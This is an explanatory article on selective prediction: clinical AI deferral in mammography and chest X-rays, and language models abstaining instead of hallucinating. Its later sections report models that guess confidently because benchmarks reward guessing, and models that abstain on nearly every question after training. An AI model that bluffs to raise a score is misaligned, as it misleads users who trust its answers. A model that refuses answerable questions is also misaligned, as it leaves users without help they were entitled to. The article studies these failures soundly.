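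Suppose the archive holds 200 cancers and 12,000 healthy women, and the program calls every scan with a score below 0.5 healthy. Among scans scoring between 0.4 and 0.5, clinicians found 7 cancers and wrongly flagged 80 healthy women. Deferring these scans would raise sensitivity by 3.5 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.7. CoDoC would defer them if sensitivity and specificity had equal weight, and would keep doing so unless sensitivity carried less than about 16% of the total weight.

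The smoothing matters when the archive has few cancers, because many pairs of thresholds then fit the past cases equally well, and some of them will fail on new ones. With large archives, CoDoC gave nearly the same results as a direct search for thresholds like that of Leibig and colleagues.

The largest breast-screening test used stored records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months, a period long enough to include cancers that screening missed. Two readers had examined each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. CoDoC used either the program's answer or the decision these readers had recorded.

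| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The version tuned for specificity needed 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1. By the rates in the table, it reduced false alarms by about a fifth, although the abstract says 25%. The version tuned for sensitivity raised false alarms from 3.9% to 4.9% of healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues still count its specificity as "non-inferior", because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. In a screening program, a five-point rise in false alarms could more than double the number of healthy women called back.

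In a test on 7,074 American breast exams, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by more than three points.

Deferral did not always help. Among 23,954 people who had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test at tuberculosis screening centers in Dhaka, CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of five commercial programs, but not for the two most accurate ones. Dvijotham and colleagues then fitted the deferral rule of a more flexible version to the test cases themselves. This should have made it look better than it was, but it still gained almost nothing. The radiologists were much less accurate than these two programs, and they did not do better in any group of cases that could be identified from the programs' scores.

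Other researchers have applied the idea to liver scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that would need 74% to 92% fewer radiologist assessments on its test sets. The system benefited because the radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the network was better at recognizing early fibrosis.

### A randomized trial in Sweden

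The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a related design on women attending screening. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

As in deferral, a machine decided which cases would get more human attention. But this is not pure abstention, because a person read every mammogram and the score measured the risk of cancer rather than the software's chance of being wrong. An obvious tumor should score 10 even though it is easy for the software to classify.

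*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection rates in the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

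| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI. The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times that of the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.20, so the trial rules out a substantial increase in interval cancers but does not establish a decrease. Sensitivity was higher with AI, and the difference was statistically significant.

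MASAI is much stronger evidence than the simulations because its radiologists knew about the software and worked with it on real patients. But the trial tested several changes at once, so it does not show which of them led to the extra cancer detections. These presumably came from the software's help in finding suspicious areas or from closer attention to mammograms with a score of 10, since removing a second reader cannot by itself reveal more cancers.

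The risk score also fails to flag many interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, on stored mammograms. The software gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, one reader instead of two would have checked the mammograms for the other 55%, although a second reader might not have seen those cancers either.

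### Reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some programs go further and issue reports on their own for chest X-rays they classify as normal with high confidence, leaving all others to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, evaluated a commercial tool of this kind against the judgment of specialist radiologists. According to Radiology Today, the tool cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study, and flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones.

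A later study by Plesner's group, also on stored X-rays, compared several thresholds. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives these results:

| Abnormal X-rays missed | Normal X-rays cleared |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

Even at the loosest threshold, the program missed a smaller share of the abnormal X-rays than the radiologists' original reports, which had missed 12.8%, but its errors tended to be more serious. At about the same sensitivity as the radiologists, it made critical misses on 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, against 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive. Plesner suggested the reason was that radiologists consider the patient's circumstances and the program does not. He concluded that a program needs higher sensitivity than a radiologist to maintain the same standard of care.

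*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at several centers, in which a program processed new X-rays without affecting care. The program labeled 20% of them normal. After experts reviewed its disagreements with the original reports, 31 clinically significant misses remained, an estimated rate of 0.05%. If that rate is a share of all X-rays, the rate among those labeled normal is about 0.25%, or one in 400. This second rate, the selective risk, matters more to a patient whose X-ray no radiologist will see.

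None of these figures measures how well radiologists read the X-rays that remain. A trial in routine British care would also face a legal obstacle. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK radiation rules require a human to sign off every report, although one autonomous reporting program already has European approval.

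### What to tell people about a deferral

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment to test whether people answer differently when they know a machine has abstained. Participants decided whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. Animals can be distant or camouflaged, and about seven in ten photographs are empty because heat or wind triggered the camera.

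The 198 participants each judged 80 photographs, all of which the model had deferred. They saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. The paper gives the averages for the first two conditions. The averages below for the last two are approximate, calculated from other averages in the paper.

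| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| "Deferred" only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that these participants expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, though the experiment did not record how long they took.

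Seeing the model's prediction improved people's accuracy when it was right, but reduced it by more when it was wrong. On photographs that the model had misjudged, accuracy fell to 41.9% with the prediction alone, which is worse than chance. People were already unsure about these photographs, so a wrong suggestion could easily change their minds. On photographs that the model had judged correctly, most people already agreed with it, so there was less room for improvement.

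The result supports hiding a model's prediction when it abstains, as Leibig and colleagues' design does. But Bondi and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, though the other effects differed slightly.

### Clinicians who undertreated after a deferral

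*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result from an online experiment with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and then chose treatments. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

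Each clinician first handled three patients without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two groups. One group saw the AI's scores for all three diseases. The other saw only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions. No real rejector finds every error, so this was close to the best case for abstention.

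The results for the decisions where the AI was wrong or deferred, and for comparable decisions without AI, were:

| Measure | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, clinicians no longer gave the extra unnecessary treatments that its wrong predictions had caused, but they missed needed treatments as often as when they saw those predictions. For every 100 decisions where a treatment was needed, they missed 11 more than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment can be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one in this condition. They conclude that hospitals should not treat deferral as a safe default, and cite Azad and colleagues, who in 2026 described deferral to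 clinicians as a "first-class safety mechanism".

One possible explanation is that clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent. They had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not mean this, but they may not have kept it in mind. The visible scores may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Participants in Bondi and colleagues' study had only one question per photograph, so they could not make either mistake.

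The overall drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Participants always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could have contributed to the later errors. The comparison between the two AI groups does not have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to one of the two versions.

Among clinicians who had never used such a tool, the share of needed treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI. Among those who had used one, it was only 2 points higher. This suggests that training could help, but the clinicians who had used such a tool were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors.

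### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

A person's accuracy on all cases sets only a loose lower limit on their accuracy on deferred ones. If a person is right on a share A of all cases and the machine defers a share s of them, the person's accuracy on the deferred cases can be as low as

(A − (1 − s)) / s, or zero if this is negative

If the machine defers 15% of cases, a person who is right on 96% of all cases could be right on as few as 73% of the deferred ones. If it defers 1%, the person could get every deferred case wrong and still be right on 96% overall.

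Volunteers who had labeled the original collection of Serengeti photographs were right about 96% of the time. The model did slightly better overall, but its predictions were right on only 57.7% of the 1,297 photographs it deferred, out of about 150,000 in the test set. If people were right on 96% of the deferred photographs, deferral would prevent about 500 errors.

In the experiment, people who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the deferred photographs that the model judged correctly and 50.5% of those it misjudged. Weighted by the proportions in the full deferred set, these figures give an accuracy of about 60%. At that rate, deferral would prevent only about 25 errors. The comparison is rough because paid participants with brief training replaced the volunteers. But both percentages come from the same participants, and they confirm that the photographs the model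 misjudged were also harder for people.

CoDoC and the German simulation avoid this problem because they use clinicians' actual decisions on the scans that the machine would defer. However, they do not account for any change in clinicians' behavior once they know that the machine has deferred. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a change can affect accuracy. A simulation based on the decisions their clinicians made without AI would have predicted 62% accuracy after a deferral, but the measured accuracy was 55%.

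### Harder cases and less practice

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes a longer-term problem in industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which may be the most difficult. Operators have to take over when something unusual happens, but they have had little recent practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge also argued that people cannot stay attentive for long while monitoring a process that rarely changes. Operators of a highly reliable system may therefore need more training than operators of an unreliable one.

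The point about monitoring applies less to deferral, since the machine alerts the person when a case needs review. The other two points apply directly. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would cut the number of photographs needing human review from about 109,000 a month to 1,000, and the review time from 302 hours to about three. A reviewer would see few photographs, and almost all of them would be difficult.

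Nash and colleagues raise the same concern about chest X-rays, based on expert opinion rather than measurements. Radiologists who see mainly complex cases may tire sooner and make more errors. They may also become less confident in calling an X-ray normal if they don't regularly see normal ones, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn what normal looks like.

Removing some normal images from radiologists' workload could plausibly improve their attention instead. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* observes that radiologists in preventive screening spend most of their time on normal images, which may make them more likely to miss an abnormality. MASAI offers limited support, since its radiologists did far less reading and screening still found more cancers. But they continued to see every kind of mammogram and had the software's help, so the trial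 did not test what happens when people receive only hard cases.

The loss of practice also depends on how much work the machine takes over. In Plesner and colleagues' first study, about 28% of the X-rays were normal. After the program cleared 120 X-rays, about 22% of the rest would still be normal, so radiologists would see normal X-rays every day. CoDoC's British results imply a much larger change, with radiologists doing two thirds fewer readings.

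The experiments with real people were too short to show how people perform at the end of a day of difficult cases, or after a year without easy ones. Bondi and colleagues' participants worked for 20 to 30 minutes, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw nine patients each.

Nash and colleagues propose giving radiologists more frequent breaks and returning a random selection of normal X-rays to their lists. If a program clears 200 of every 1,000 X-rays, returning 50 of them would reduce the number of saved readings by a quarter. It would also give radiologists practice with normal images and let the hospital check how often the program clears an X-ray it should have deferred.

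## Language models that say they do not know

A chatbot has to respond to whatever its users ask, while a program that clears chest X-rays issues only one kind of report. The chatbot's language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can abstain by writing "I don't know", so it needs no separate reject output. When it answers without the necessary information, it often produces a hallucination, a plausible but false statement.

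### Answers without a list of classes

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and many strings can express the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.15. It gives the right answer at least 95% of the time, but a rejector that requires a single reply to have a probability of at least 0.75 would withhold the answer.

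Longer replies can be partly right. If a biography contains 20 statements and each is independently right 98% of the time, the whole biography is error-free only 67% of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count any reply with a falsehood as an error, but they acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for longer replies. The model could also abstain in part, by leaving out the details it has low confidence in.

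Some questions cannot be answered because they rest on a false premise, omit necessary information or concern something nobody knows. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, but the model replies about cellphones. More knowledge of phones would not have helped the model.

Even counting abstentions takes judgment. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a separate language model to grade replies from twelve versions of open models. This grading model classified about 20% of the replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these had no explicit abstention in their first sentence.

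### Sources of a confidence score

The score that takes the least compute is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. Uncertainty about either the answer or the wording lowers it, as in the Paris example. Sampling several replies and checking how many agree in meaning can separate the two. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, so this check would have flagged them as guesses. The check is less useful for systematic errors, because the replies can agree and still be wrong. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 every time.

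A designer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Moon found that these percentages were nearly all close to the maximum. In another method, P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the designer shows the model its own answer in a new chat, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score.

Finally, a small classifier can check the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, for signs of error. Moon cites 2025 work by Orgad and colleagues, who found information about errors in these activations. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, reflect whether a problem is solvable even when the models fail to abstain. Part of the difficulty for these models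 is therefore turning an internal signal into a decision to abstain.

### A default "can't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, comes to say that it does not know. They approximated parts of the model with "features", units that tend to respond to a recognizable concept, and mapped which features activate or suppress others. They tested the map by changing the features' strength in the original model.

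When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. The chat format seems to activate them, so the model declines by default. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball", because features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

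The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. The circuit therefore works more like a novelty rejector for names than an estimate of whether the answer is right.

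The explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorize them. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model with roughly calibrated probabilities to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday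 facts. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage developers from doing so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the hundred-case example, a model that answers everything would earn 90.9 points on average, while one that abstains on the 15 hard cases would earn 81.9, even though it avoids about two thirds of the errors.

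OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models from that year, tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeated the comparison and added a test in which both models were told never to abstain. In that test, the newer model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, almost the same as the older one. When it was free to abstain, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The newer model therefore lost about one right answer for every ten errors it avoided by abstaining.

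### Chow's rule as an exam instruction

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

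This is positive exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 4 points less, so the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t = 0.25. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to t = 0, or c = 1, where abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer.

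In the hundred cases, a target of 0.75 reverses the ranking. Answering everything scores 90.9 − 3 × 9.1 = 63.6, while abstaining on the hard cases scores 81.9 − 3 × 3.1 = 72.6.

The new part of the proposal is telling the model the penalty for errors. Many earlier tests also penalized errors, but without stating the penalty to the models. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single model can do best at every stated penalty, whereas if the penalty is unstated, a model that often abstains does best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains does best under others.

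The *Nature* paper tested the idea on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. It also tested a simple rejector, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The scores below are points per 100 questions, and the last three columns apply a penalty of 1 for each error:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with rejector | Penalty not announced | Penalty announced | Announced, with rejector |
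|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The rejector lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised their scores under the announced penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave it out. Announcing the penalty also helped without the rejector. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough: at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the rejector, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

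### Abstaining without following the target

A model can abstain more for reasons unrelated to the target. Moon announced targets to the twelve open-model versions, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". For comparison, Moon also applied a threshold outside the model, using P(True) scores calibrated on labeled questions. The shares of 500 questions answered were:

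| Target t | Target announced | Target and "I abstain" line | Outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 7% | 46% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 8% | 4% |

A model that followed the target would answer fewer questions as the target rose. Given only the target, these models answered slightly more as it rose. The extra line made them abstain on about nine questions in ten, whatever the target. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, the target barely changed their decisions.

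The outside threshold responded to the target as intended, and at t = 0.5 it also scored clearly higher. But when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it at t = 0.75 to another set about more obscure subjects, it scored worse than always abstaining. Moon tested only small and medium-sized open models on short factual questions. The larger models in the *Nature* test did respond to the target, at least in the right direction.

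### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model on examples in which "I don't know" is the desired reply. They check whether the model tends to answer each training question correctly. If it does, they use its own answer as the target, and if it doesn't, they use "I don't know". They can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and a scoring rule rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. Moon reports that Che and colleagues found in 2026 that this method can lead a model to abstain on every question, the same failure that SelectiveNet's coverage penalty was meant to prevent.

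Moon trained one open model, OLMo 3, to follow targets of 0.5 and 0.9 on 2,276 trivia questions, then tested it on other targets. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to more than 93%. Training on four targets instead of two made the model answer fewer questions as the target rose, but the same sentence still made it answer almost all of them. A safety measure that depends on such training could fail after a harmless change in wording.

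This was one training recipe. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it scored higher than always abstaining would have at a target of 0.75, which was not used in training. Moon also cites a 2025 paper by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained separately for each penalty beat an outside threshold when penalties were high.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can do well on obscure trivia and still answer questions it should challenge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details, outdated information or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it concentrates on.

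One plausible reason is that reasoning training mostly rewards solving problems that have a solution. A model trained this way gets little practice at recognizing that a problem lacks a necessary number, so it may make one up. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

### The "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. When the test came out in November 2025, four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

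Scores have since risen a great deal, even though a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' own results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

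The page defines this rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

It leaves right answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. The published figures are enough to work out the rest for two models, give or take rounding:

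| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial or abstained | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 per error | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of about 69%, but only about 22% of its replies are wrong. It is more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once errors carry a penalty of 1, and its lead is far larger at a penalty of 3.

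A model's hallucination rate can rise while the model improves. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, answered more often when unsure than its predecessor did. Its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, but its main score was 7 points better, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

### Too much abstention, and scores that reward it

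A model can easily reach a low hallucination rate, like a low selective risk, by declining to answer nearly every question. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model of that size stores few obscure facts, so it probably abstained on most questions. The main score is harder to exploit this way, because a model that always abstains gets zero.

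A model that abstains too often also withholds correct answers. With the "I abstain" line and a target of 0.5, OLMo 3 declined to answer 483 of Moon's 500 questions, although it would have answered 32% of those correctly. A large model can also be too cautious. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident.

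Users may prefer a confident reply. WildBench, the only one of Kalai and colleagues' ten tests that could give partial credit for abstaining, uses real requests from chatbot users. The grading model is told to score replies 3 or 4 out of 10 if they do not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 if they are fair but may contain factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a reply with a hallucination. Moon also found that models became more overconfident on multiple-choice questions after preference training, which teaches a model to produce replies that raters favor. Their confidence rose by about nine percentage points relative to their accuracy. Temperature scaling could correct most of this, so the training had done little harm to the ranking of answers by confidence.

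The right target also depends on what the user is doing. The *Nature* paper notes that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Test instructions can state a target, but users rarely do, so a model would have to infer it from the request. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, since a model can also hedge or give a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday.

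A score can also be gamed through the grader or the questions. Language models grade many tests, and they sometimes accept long wrong answers as right. Developers could train on published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private to check for this, and across 86 models the average difference between public and private scores was only 0.2 points.

### A larger model, a search or a question

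When a model says "I don't know", the system can pass the question on, for instance from a small model to a larger one in a cascade. Suppose the small model uses 1 unit of compute per question and the large one uses 20. If the small model answers 85 of the hundred cases and passes on the 15 hard ones, the total is 100 + 15 × 20 = 400 units, compared with 2,000 for using the large model throughout. If the large model gets 12 of those 15 right, the expected number of errors falls from 9.1 to 6.1.

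A small model can be good at recognizing its limits. In OpenAI's example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out how confident it is. But the large model in a cascade also needs a way to abstain, or the cascade will replace "I don't know" with a guess. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, at 53%, but on the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of abstaining. As the last model in a cascade, it would have turned most of the abstentions it couldn't replace with correct answers into errors.

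A search tool can give a model facts that calibration cannot. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more questions, and required models to cite sources for their factual claims. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search reduced the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, from about 60% to 30%. On the research questions, citations to sources that did not exist or did not match fell from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so a user who checks only that a source exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

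Kalai and colleagues add that search does not change the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for abstaining, a guess still has the higher expected score. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

When a request is ambiguous, a model can often get the missing information only from the user. Suppose a request has two readings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the user's reply would settle which is right, Chow's rule favors asking whenever an interruption is less than 0.4 times as bad as an error. OpenAI cites its published guidelines for model behavior, under which asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

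The model also has to choose a useful question. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient with shortness of breath and swollen ankles to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then had it complete a sentence about the one thing to ask next. It chose chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. The researchers could not tell from the model's internal features whether it had compared the two diagnoses or simply associated the symptoms with chest pain.

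An agent is a program that carries out many steps on its own, so a wrong assumption can spoil all the work that follows. Suppose a task depends on ten independent decisions, and the agent is 99% likely to be right on eight of them and 70% likely on the other two. If it never asks the user, it gets all ten right 45% of the time. If it asks about the two doubtful ones and gets correct answers, this rises to 92%. Asking about the other eight as well would add at most eight percentage points and interrupt the user eight more times.

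The tests that developers use to compare agents may discourage such questions. SWE-bench, an influential test in which agents repair software, gives a response that expresses uncertainty no more credit than a faulty repair. However, τ²-Bench Telecom, a technical-support test, requires agents to consult the user, because the two have to coordinate their actions to solve the problem.
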